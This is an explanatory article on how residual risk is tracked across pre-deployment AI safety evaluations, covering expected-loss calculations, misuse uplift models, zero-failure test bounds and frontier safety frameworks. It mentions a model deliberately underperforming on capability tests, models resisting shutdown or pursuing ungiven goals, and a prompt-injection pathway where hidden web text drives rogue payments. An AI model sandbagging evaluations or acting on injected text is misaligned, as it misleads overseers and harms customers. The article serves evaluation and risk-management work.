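# Tracking residual risk across pre-deployment AI safety evaluations

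## From a test result to a decision to deploy

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI system, run before its release to inform the decision whether to release it. Developers and outside organisations run many such tests on the most capable systems. Developers commonly publish the results in a "system card", a document that also describes how they trained the system and where it falls short. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards that the developer has shown to work. Tracking it means keeping one record across these tests of which harms each test bears on and how much risk remains.

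Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and defence have kept records of this kind for decades. The practice is still new in AI, and there is no established method for it. AI companies use some parts of one, researchers have proposed others, and a few have a long history in other industries but almost none in AI.

### What testers look for, and who they are

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capability tests from tests of behaviour, which it calls alignment evaluations. A capability test measures whether a system can do something dangerous, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code to exploit it. An alignment evaluation measures whether the system is inclined to use such abilities harmfully, for example to resist shutdown or to pursue goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. Because a system can be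 both very capable and well behaved, the paper suggests the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm were it misused or to misbehave. Reassurance then has to come from strong controls on misuse and strong evidence about behaviour.

Safeguard tests check whether a system's protections hold under attack. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or automated programs try to get past the system's refusals and filters. Some companies also pay bounties to outsiders who report a way through. The best-known type of human study, the uplift trial, compares how well participants perform a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for one, with and without the system's help.

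Any of these can come from the developer's own staff, who know the design and have the deepest access, from outside researchers given access by the developer, or from an independent auditor who judges whether release is safe. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues thought the supply of such auditors was under-developed. Three years later, testing is still uneven. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their internal and external testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, the highest grade, and four companies received an F.

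### Forty results and one decision

A hypothetical developer is about to release an assistant that can browse the web, run code and act in its customers' accounts. The release manager has forty test results, including these four. The system solves 61% of a set of hacking exercises. It refuses 98.7% of a set of harmful requests. An outside red team found three ways past the filters, and engineers have closed two of them. Volunteers using the system completed slightly more steps of a laboratory protocol than volunteers using a search engine, though the difference could be due to chance.

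These forty results are not enough to decide whether the developer should release the assistant, and more results of the same sort would not help. The hacking score of 61% might bear on the risk that an unskilled criminal uses the assistant to break into a hospital's network, or on the risk that the assistant, while working on a customer's code, breaks into something it was told to leave alone. These harms have different remedies, and 61% is not the probability of either. The 1.3% of requests that the assistant fails to refuse may be trivial if the harm requires thousands of successful requests, but very serious if it requires only one and the attacker can keep trying. Thirty of the forty results could concern the same two or three harms, while none concerns the chance that text hidden in a web page induces the assistant to send a customer's money to a stranger.

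The numbers are invented, but reviewers make the same complaint about real evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. One of its reviewers warned that even in these tests, the reasoning linking a given evaluation to the risk "is usually absent". These gaps matter because companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes.

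*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, so their results alone cannot express risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to use the results in a risk model that could. More careful testing would not solve this. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) extends the point to the deployment decision. Even complete results leave open whether to deploy, how long anyone may rely on the conclusion, and what to do when a component changes. The paper therefore proposes separate records for the test result, the assessment of what that result supports, and the decision. Passing a test would not automatically change the assessment, and the assessment would not authorise anything. Srivastava, an independent researcher, states that nobody has validated the proposal empirically, but keeping the three records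 separate is useful whether or not the rest of his scheme works.

### A water heater

Engineers' terms for this are easiest to learn from an ordinary example, such as an electric water heater in a rented flat. The heater has a closed steel tank, a heating element, and a thermostat that switches the element off when the water is hot enough.

The hazard is the hot water under pressure. In the international standards that Ziosi and colleagues summarise, a hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or disease-causing organisms. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone. An AI system's ability to write working attack code is also a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI companies focus on abilities like this one and look less systematically at the setting in which people will use the system, which can also be a source of risk.

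An engineer can test a named risk, which is a specific way of coming to harm, written down with its cause, event and consequence. One such risk is that the thermostat sticks in the on position, the water overheats until the tank bursts, and the burst injures whoever is nearby. "The tank is dangerous" is too vague to test. NASA's *Technical Risk Management*, a chapter of guidance for the agency's systems engineers, similarly describes a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, including the uncertainty about the likelihood and consequence.

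The same heater carries other risks. Hot water may scald a child. If the landlord stores the water too cool, bacteria may grow in it, and a tenant may catch pneumonia from the shower spray. A pressure test on the tank provides evidence about the risk of a burst, but not about these two risks. Turning the thermostat down makes scalding less likely but bacteria more likely. So "the heater is safer now" means little unless we know which harm is now less likely, and the same is true of saying an AI system is safer because its developer has improved a score.

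A risk pathway is the chain of events that leads from something the system does, or something people do with it, to harm. In the burst, the thermostat sticks, the water passes its normal boiling point, the pressure climbs, the relief valve fails to open, the steel gives way, and someone is standing there. NASA describes scenarios this way, as an initiating event followed by others that may or may not occur and that make the outcome better or worse. Writing out the chain is useful because each link is a place where a test could yield evidence or somebody could stop the sequence.

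Srivastava distinguishes failure from two other pathways to harm, intended behaviour and misuse. The heater can scald the child while working as intended, by delivering water at exactly the temperature on the dial. The landlord can misuse it by running radiators off a tank that the manufacturer built only for taps. Likewise, an AI system can injure someone while doing what its designers meant it to do, or it can help a fraudster as competently as it helps everyone else. Testers who look only for errors will miss these cases.

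A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Some of a water heater's safeguards are part of the heater, such as the relief valve and a second thermostat that cuts the power, while others are outside it, such as a yearly visit from a plumber. AI safeguards can also be inside or outside the model. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but they also filter its inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and require a person to approve certain actions. Bengio and colleagues find no combination of safeguards perfectly reliable, which is why developers tend to layer them. Engineers in older fields know the limits of their safeguards from long experience, but there is much less evidence about AI safeguards. Many are recent, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.

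The decision to deploy concerns the whole configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Similarly, a tenant lives with a heater as installed, and if a decorator has blocked its relief pipe with filler, the manufacturer's test certificates are still accurate but no longer of much use. Srivastava gives the example of a language model with good benchmark scores that a company has connected to a payment tool, with reviewers who approve requests with little scrutiny and a monitoring system that no one is responsible for. The National Academies report a review by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, who found that evaluations typically look at the technical artefact in isolation and pointed to system safety engineering in aerospace as the better example.

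The responsible decision-maker also has to state how much residual risk is acceptable. This level is called the risk tolerance. For the heater, the decision-maker might be the landlord, within limits set by law. Some industries state the level as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

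AI has no comparable figures. Bengio and colleagues report that companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through their policies and habits, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Official texts call for a judgement about whether residual risk is acceptable, but don't set the acceptable level. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls on organisations to compare residual risk with an explicit tolerance, but leaves the choice of tolerance to organisations, communities, regulators and the norms of each sector. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to ensure that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable.

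### Why engineers list risks, and what AI developers have borrowed

Projects in aerospace, nuclear power and defence keep a list of risks rather than a count of passed tests, for reasons that the heater already suggests. A hundred passed tests of the tank's steel provide no evidence that the relief valve works. Evidence about a single risk may come from a bench test, a calculation and a service record, and writing the risk down gives engineers one place to compare them. The people who chair a project review also need to know what could still go wrong, which a list of passes doesn't show. NASA's engineers write a statement for each risk, set the level that will trigger action, report the risk's status at reviews, and continue their countermeasures until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also watch for new risks and for old ones that they can retire. Until late 2008, the agency relied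 almost exclusively on managing individual risks in this way during a project. It then added a process for using information about risk earlier, when engineers are still choosing between designs and a bad risk is presumably cheaper to avoid.

AI developers began to borrow from this tradition in 2023, when several of them published frontier AI safety frameworks. In these mostly voluntary documents, a company describes how it will identify and respond to serious risks from its most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core of a framework is a conditional promise. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological or chemical weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, add controls on deployment and monitor use in real time. Frameworks commonly require the developer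 to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and, after adding them, to produce either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

The frameworks now use the vocabulary of risk, but they usually still require action when a model reaches a certain capability. Such a rule can be sensible and easy to apply without showing how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds as proxies for risk that capture the possibility of harm but often leave out circumstances such as who is trying to cause it. A developer then finds it hard to justify one set of safeguards over another, because no concrete accident scenario connects the threshold to the safeguards. The frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

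The link between test findings and deployment decisions is also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies. Their median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven scored 0% on the involvement of internal audit. Other high-risk industries use such roles to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connected the breach of a threshold to a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, better tests will not by themselves make a release safer, because no one is required to act on a bad result.

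### What would a safer release look like?

Suppose that the developer with forty results postpones its release by a month to run more evaluations, and finishes with sixty. Any method of tracking residual risk must specify what evidence would show that the extra month made the release safer. The twenty extra results are not enough, and neither is a higher pass rate, which the developer could have achieved by choosing easier tests.

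Suppose a landlord is worried that a flat's water heater might burst, and a plumber spends a month working on it. If she finds the relief valve seized and replaces it, the flat is safer. If she finds that the valve works, the flat is no safer than before, but the landlord has better grounds for letting it. If she finds the valve seized and the landlord leaves the heater off, the tenant is safer without any repair, but has no hot water. If she spends the month timing how quickly the tank warms up, the tenant is no safer and the landlord learns nothing about the risk of a burst. All four cases could produce equally long reports. To tell them apart, the landlord needs to know which named risk the work concerned, what he had reason to believe about that risk before and after the work, and whether the plumber examined the heater that the tenant will use.

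## What residual risk measures

To tell whether the plumber's month of work made the flat safer, the landlord needs a measure of risk that the work could change. Engineers distinguish between inherent risk and residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk of a burst tank before counting the relief valve, the second thermostat or any other safeguard. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting only the safeguards that somebody has shown to work. Until the plumber tests the valve, the landlord should assume a burst is as likely as it would be without the valve.

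Srivastava uses inherent and residual risk for different purposes. Inherent risk determines how closely the developer must examine a pathway. If the harm could be severe or irreversible, the pathway stays in a high-consequence class however good its safeguards are. Otherwise a developer could cite a safeguard as a reason not to test it. Residual risk applies to one configured system, and whoever approves the release compares it with the risk tolerance.

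Developers often report capability levels, test scores or severity in place of residual risk. These can inform an estimate of residual risk, but they don't replace it. A capability level stays the same when the developer cuts off the model's access to the internet, though the risk may fall a great deal. A test score, such as the assistant's 98.7% refusal rate, depends on which tasks the testers chose. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is.

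### A worked expected loss

None of the forty test results concerned the chance that text hidden in a web page induces the assistant to send a customer's money to a stranger. Srivastava's paper sets out what the developer would need to know about a pathway like this one. For a single pathway in a single configured system:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity given failure and harm

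The developer has to define each term before putting in any numbers. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the unit of exposure is one task in which the assistant reads web pages and can make payments. A failure occurs when the assistant tries to make a payment the customer didn't ask for. The harm is that the money leaves the account, and the severity is the amount in pounds. The developer is considering a safeguard outside the model, in which the payment service would ask the customer to confirm any new payee.

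| | Without the confirmation step | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a task leads to a rogue payment attempt | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that the customer loses money, given an attempt | 50% | 2% |
| Average loss when the customer loses money | £400 | £1,000 |
| Expected loss per task | 10p | 1p |
| Expected loss over ten million tasks a year | £1,000,000 | £100,000 |

Ten million tasks produce 5,000 rogue attempts. Even without the safeguard, half of these fail because the account is short of money or the hidden text gives the wrong bank details, leaving 2,500 thefts. The confirmation step reduces thefts by a factor of 25, to 100, but the average loss rises because the requests that customers approve without reading are mostly for large invoices. Expected loss therefore falls by a factor of only 10, from an inherent risk of £1 million a year to a residual risk of £100,000.

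The failure rate is the same in both columns, so a developer that tested only the model would miss the tenfold reduction in risk from adding the confirmation step. The test score would also stay the same if an engineer removed the step to make payments quicker, which would multiply the expected loss by ten.

Each factor needs its own evidence. To estimate the failure rate, testers have to run the assistant on tasks like the ones customers will give it, with a realistic share of pages that carry hidden instructions. A test made up entirely of attack pages would give far too high a rate. To estimate the chance of harm given failure, testers can send rogue payment requests straight to the payment service and count how many get through, instead of waiting for the assistant to go wrong once in 2,000 tasks. They have to estimate severity from other sources, such as records of past fraud, because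 no test of the model will measure it.

The multiplication is sound because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, but it is unknown whether using it leads to better release decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about R-BED's usefulness but reports no study of any of them.

The expected loss also doesn't show whether harms would happen all at once. If one criminal plants the same text on a popular website, the year's 100 thefts might all happen in an afternoon, when the developer has nobody free to stop them. The expected loss would still be £100,000. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one stress scenario, a severe but plausible case worked through without assigning it a probability, wherever a harm could be severe or irreversible or the system has authority to act at scale. The formula also needs a measure of severity on which twice the number means twice the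 harm. Pounds and hours of outage meet this requirement, but for harms such as damage to someone's dignity, an assessor can estimate only the chance of reaching a stated level.

### Harm without a failure, and what to write for an unknown

An earlier paper by Srivastava and Tanmay Sah used a similar formula but assumed that harm requires a failure. R-BED drops this assumption and uses separate calculations for intended behaviour and misuse.

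For intended behaviour, the expected loss is the chance that correct behaviour causes harm, multiplied by the expected severity of that harm. Suppose a customer tells the assistant to move his savings into a fund, the assistant does so correctly, and the fund collapses. Making the assistant more reliable will not reduce this loss, because the calculation doesn't include a failure rate. Estimating the loss requires evidence of what happens to people when the system works as designed.

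For misuse, the expected loss is P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt and the controls) × expected severity given success. The attempt rate is hard to estimate because it changes with the system. Criminals hear which assistants are useful to them and go elsewhere when the safeguards improve. An estimate therefore applies only to the version tested and the amount of effort the testers put in.

The pathways can overlap. The hidden-text theft is both a failure of the assistant and misuse by whoever planted the text. Adding the expected losses from each pathway could count such a theft twice, so the sum is an upper limit on the total expected loss.

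Developers often have no evidence for one of the factors. R-BED then requires the record to contain either an upper bound or an explicit abstention with a reason, never a zero. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers force 60 attempts at a refund above the permitted limit, and a check outside the model blocks all of them. The record shows a risk of at most 6% per attempt, the lowest upper bound that 60 trials without a failure can support at the confidence level he uses. There are no outcome data for harm caused by the refund policy itself, so the record shows an abstention. It lists fraud insurance as a transfer of risk, because insurance pays for the harm without preventing any.

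This matters most when somebody adds up the entries in the register, because a blank read as zero adds nothing to the total. Recording an abstention keeps the question open, and R-BED's rules forbid full deployment while an open question concerns a high-consequence harm.

### From red-team hours to an annual figure

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) carries a misuse calculation through to a release decision. A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to know whether its safeguards reduce that risk enough. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and only attempts that last more than two weeks count.

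The developer begins by measuring how much extra effort its safeguards require of an attacker. Experts write a set of requests representative of those a novice would make. Red team members try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

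Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when one would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then uses the adjusted curves to estimate *E(r)*, the time someone must spend evading safeguards to have *r* requests answered.

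Hours of effort are not yet a risk. To convert them, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long people persist before giving up, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who persists for time *t* succeeds. The integral is therefore the chance of success averaged over everyone who tries.

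The developer needs three versions of *p(t)*. Experts estimate one for a world without the assistant, and they use capability tests to estimate another for the assistant without safeguards. The version for the protected assistant comes from the red team's results. Someone who makes *Q* requests per week needs *r/Q* weeks to make *r* requests of the unprotected assistant, and *r/Q* + *E(r)* weeks to get the same answers from the protected one. The developer shifts the curve accordingly:

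*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r/Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r/Q*)

The uplift is the annual risk with the protected assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the no-assistant case contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip, given how the authors define their terms.)

As another hypothetical example, suppose people make 100 attempts a year and must spend two extra weeks evading safeguards for every week's worth of requests. Everything then takes three times as long, so they get as far in twelve weeks with the protected assistant as in four weeks with the unprotected one.

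| How long people persist | Attempts per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 36 weeks | 10 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

If each success does £5 million of damage, the unprotected assistant adds £37 million a year to the risk and the protected assistant adds £4 million. The developer compares the added risk with a threshold it derived from its own risk levels. If the threshold is £5 million a year, it may release the protected assistant.

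But if the experts had estimated 150 attempts, the uplift would be £6 million and the developer could not release the assistant, even though the red team's results would be the same. The number of attempts comes from expert judgement, and work on the safeguards will not improve that estimate.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The assumption that people make the same number of attempts with and without the assistant looks especially doubtful given Srivastava's account of misuse. If a capable assistant leads people to try who otherwise never would have, the true uplift is larger than the calculated one. The method works best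 where an attacker needs many requests over several weeks, and Clymer and colleagues say that the argument is hard to make where a few requests would be enough.

The same model can estimate how fast the risk would rise if the safeguards failed. In one simulation with illustrative settings, a method of getting past every safeguard becomes available to all users, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would have time to act, but it would be too late if attackers needed only days.

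The choice of baseline also affects the result. Uplift is an example of marginal risk, which Ziosi and colleagues define as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. Clymer and colleagues use a world without the assistant as the baseline, but some developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's. In the example, comparing the protected assistant with a rival's equally capable but unprotected one would give an uplift of minus £33 million, even though the protected assistant would still contribute to the same 1.6 successes a year. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could rise unnoticed if every developer measures itself against a baseline that keeps moving.

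### Reporting results before and after safeguards

The uplift calculation needs test results for the assistant both with and without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish both. Outsiders need the results without safeguards to judge how much harm would follow if someone stole the model or found a way past its filters, and the results with safeguards to judge whether the safeguards work.

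Their demonstration used models that have long since been replaced. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic harmful requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The chemistry scores alone would have made the two models look about equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they relied on questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They describe their cut-offs for acceptable scores as arbitrary.

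Publishing both results would let outsiders see how much difference the safeguards make. It would not give them the residual risk, because neither result includes how many people will attempt misuse or how much damage they would do.

### How three frameworks treat acceptance

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refers to residual risk by name in Measure 2.6, under which an organisation should demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe and that its residual negative risk does not exceed the tolerance. The framework is voluntary. It leaves the choice of tolerance to others, and organisations also have to work out how to calculate residual risk. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) classes the framework as a "functional" approach, which lists the activities an organisation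 must perform and the outcomes they should achieve. NIST's cybersecurity catalogue is much more detailed, with about 1,000 controls, but in 2023 Ee and colleagues knew of no equivalent for AI.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels mark inherent risk. A corporate governance body considers residual risk later, without quantifying it, when it decides whether the safety case for each level the model has reached is adequate. The body could reach a sound decision this way, but outsiders would not learn how much risk it had accepted.

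The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the most specific of the three. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer must estimate each serious risk, apply criteria for accepting it, and give its reasons for going ahead. The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, abilities the tests failed to bring out, and people getting round the safeguards.

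The Code lets developers express the estimate in different forms, such as "moderate", "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Two developers could therefore both comply and produce estimates that can't be compared.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what compliance might look like. It is a template based mainly on the Code, from a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The developer judges whether each selected risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The template still sorts models into tiers by capability. For cyberattacks, a model reaches one tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Each tier has a list of required safeguards, but METR warns that the lists may not be sufficient,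 so a developer could implement every safeguard listed and still not know how much risk remained.

### Are the numbers false precision?

A figure like £4 million a year seems more certain than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

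Replacing the numbers with words does not solve this problem. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against impact, with a rating in each cell. Suppose that "unlikely" means a chance of 1% to 10% a year, "likely" means anything above that, and "high" impact means a loss of £10 million to £100 million. A 9% chance of losing £90 million is "unlikely" and "high". An 11% chance of losing £11 million is "likely" and "high", so it gets the worse rating, although its expected loss is £1.2 million and the other's is £8.1 million. Anyone who sees only the ratings will prioritise the risk with the smaller expected loss. A 2% chance of losing £12 million gets the same rating as the 9% chance of losing £90 million, although its expected loss is less than a thirtieth as large.

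One response would be to give up on estimates and rely on capability thresholds and good judgement. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that this makes matters worse. The three write in their own names in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They reviewed the frameworks of five companies, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and concluded that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan for estimating it. A company that leaves out the number, they argue, is still assuming that the remaining risk is low enough, and nobody can check the assumption. They want developers to publish:

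- the total risk they expect to impose
- how reliable their safeguards are
- how often their tests give false alarms and how often they miss a danger
- how much residual risk they will accept

Developers should also explain how they arrived at each figure, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more.

Collman and colleagues think that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest figures to show that AI companies should stop. Readers can accept the argument about numbers without sharing that view. But the argument doesn't resolve the worry about false precision, because publishing a guess doesn't make it any better founded.

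Probabilistic risk assessment offers a partial answer. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power developed it to estimate the chance of accidents too rare to estimate from past accidents alone. They break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. In a nuclear plant, they estimate the chance of each sequence that could damage the reactor core, which shows them where an extra safeguard would reduce the risk most.

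*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI without requiring exact probabilities. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. Joe Rogero is an author of both this paper and the MIRI critique, so the agreement between the two on the value of estimates shouldn't count as independent support.

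Broad bands help more with false precision than with error. An engineer assessing a power network can combine the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network has no such separable parts, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. If the assessors have not listed the sequence of events that leads to harm, a wide band will be as wrong as a single figure. Bands also have boundaries, like the cells of a matrix. Their advantage is that the reasoning is recorded, so a reviewer who disagrees with one assumption can change it and recalculate.

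In the misuse example, the single figure of £4 million is below the developer's £5 million threshold, so the developer would release the assistant. Rounded to an order of magnitude, the uplift is between £1 million and £10 million a year. The threshold lies inside that band, so the developer doesn't yet know whether the risk is acceptable. It can look for the input that would settle the question. Another month of red-teaming might not help, because the testers would learn more about how long the safeguards take to evade but not about whether 100 or 150 people will try.

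## How far a test result can lower a risk estimate

Red-teaming can measure how often a system fails, but not how many people will attempt misuse. Suppose testers run the assistant on 300 realistic web tasks and it never attempts a rogue payment. The developer can lower its estimate of the failure rate, but not to zero, because an assistant that fails once in 2,000 tasks, like the one in the worked example, would complete 300 tasks without failing 86% of the time.

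### Zero failures in *n* trials

If the assistant fails on a proportion *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of *p* for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

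When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% limit) | Failures at that rate in ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Srivastava gives the first three counts. (His refund agent's 60 clean attempts supported a limit of 6% because he used a two-sided interval there, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025. The formula above gives 5%.)

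For the payment assistant, 300 tasks without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. With the confirmation step in place, that rate would mean an expected loss of £2 million a year, 20 times the figure in the worked example. So a developer with a tolerance of £500,000 could not use this result to justify release.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were above 1%, a run of 300 clean tasks would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

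A system can also meet a failure-rate target and still fail the test for it. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million tasks without a failure. One with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs nearly five million trials to support the same claim. Measuring a low rate takes more trials than bounding it. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million samples.

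All these counts assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use. Three hundred rewordings of one malicious web page are not 300 independent trials, because an assistant that resists one wording will probably resist most of the others. The developer also can't rerun the same 300 tasks after fixing a failure and count them as new trials, because the engineers had seen those tasks when they designed the fix. Running more trials won't correct for differences between test conditions and deployment.

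### Very low rates, and the Bayesian reply

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the bound requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Butler and Finelli replied that this assumes the versions fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish this independence at such low rates either.

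Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief on the evidence. Suppose an engineer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then watches a program run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it runs another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). She can therefore give it a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without failing, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another 1,000*t* hours.

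Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, the refund limit may be enforced outside the model by a few lines of ordinary code, and an engineer who has inspected them might think it 50% likely that they contain no fault. Suppose that if there is a fault, every failure rate is equally likely. Then 300 clean trials raise the probability that the code is faultless from 50% to 99.7%, because most of the possible faults would have caused a failure by then.

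But the engineer may have a particular kind of fault in mind, such as a rounding error that lets through one bad refund in 100,000. A clean run of 300 is almost as likely with that fault as without it, so the chance that the code is faultless stays at about 50%. The two calculations differ only in what they assume about a fault nobody has seen. A Bayesian can therefore justify a lower failure rate than the zero-failure bound allows, but only with evidence about the design. For a language model, which samples each response at random from many possible ones, even the initial 50% chance of being faultless would be hard to defend.

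### What a negative capability test is worth

A developer runs a capability test to learn whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, but the test may miss an ability that is there.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the ability, so that the prior probability for any one of them is 10%. The test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. It therefore misses 20 dangerous models and correctly clears 855 harmless ones. Of the 875 models with a negative result, 20 are dangerous, which is 2.3%. In general, where π is the prior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

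P(ability present, given a negative result) = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

The detection rate depends on elicitation, meaning the work testers do to bring out what a model can do, such as giving it suitable tools, better instructions or further training. If poor elicitation reduces detection to 30%, the test misses 70 of the 100 dangerous models, and a negative result leaves a 7.6% probability that the model is dangerous. At 5% detection, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so a negative result leaves the probability at its original 10%. The test report might look the same in all three cases.

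Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers using a benchmark of software flaws found GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of one common type. Another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but testers of newer models still have no principled way to tell whether they have reached the limit of what a model can do.

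Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a system's abilities. That is right if an upper bound means a guarantee. In the Bayesian calculation, a negative result can still lower the probability that the system has a given ability, but only as far as the developer can justify the test's assumed detection rate. The 80% and 30% above are invented, and developers will often have no measured figures to use instead.

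Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is easier for misuse, because testers only have to be better than likely attackers at bringing out the ability, and they can use models without safety training or fine-tune a model for the dangerous task. A model that acts against its developer might deliberately do badly on the test. Fine-tuning may help there too, but only for abilities that people can demonstrate in training examples. A developer worried about such a model should assume a low detection rate, so a negative result hardly lowers the risk estimate.

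The risk estimate after a test also depends on the prior. With an 80% detection rate, a negative result lowers a prior of 50% to 17%. A developer that expects each new model to be more capable than the last can't keep using a prior of 10%.

### Combining safeguards, and combining tests

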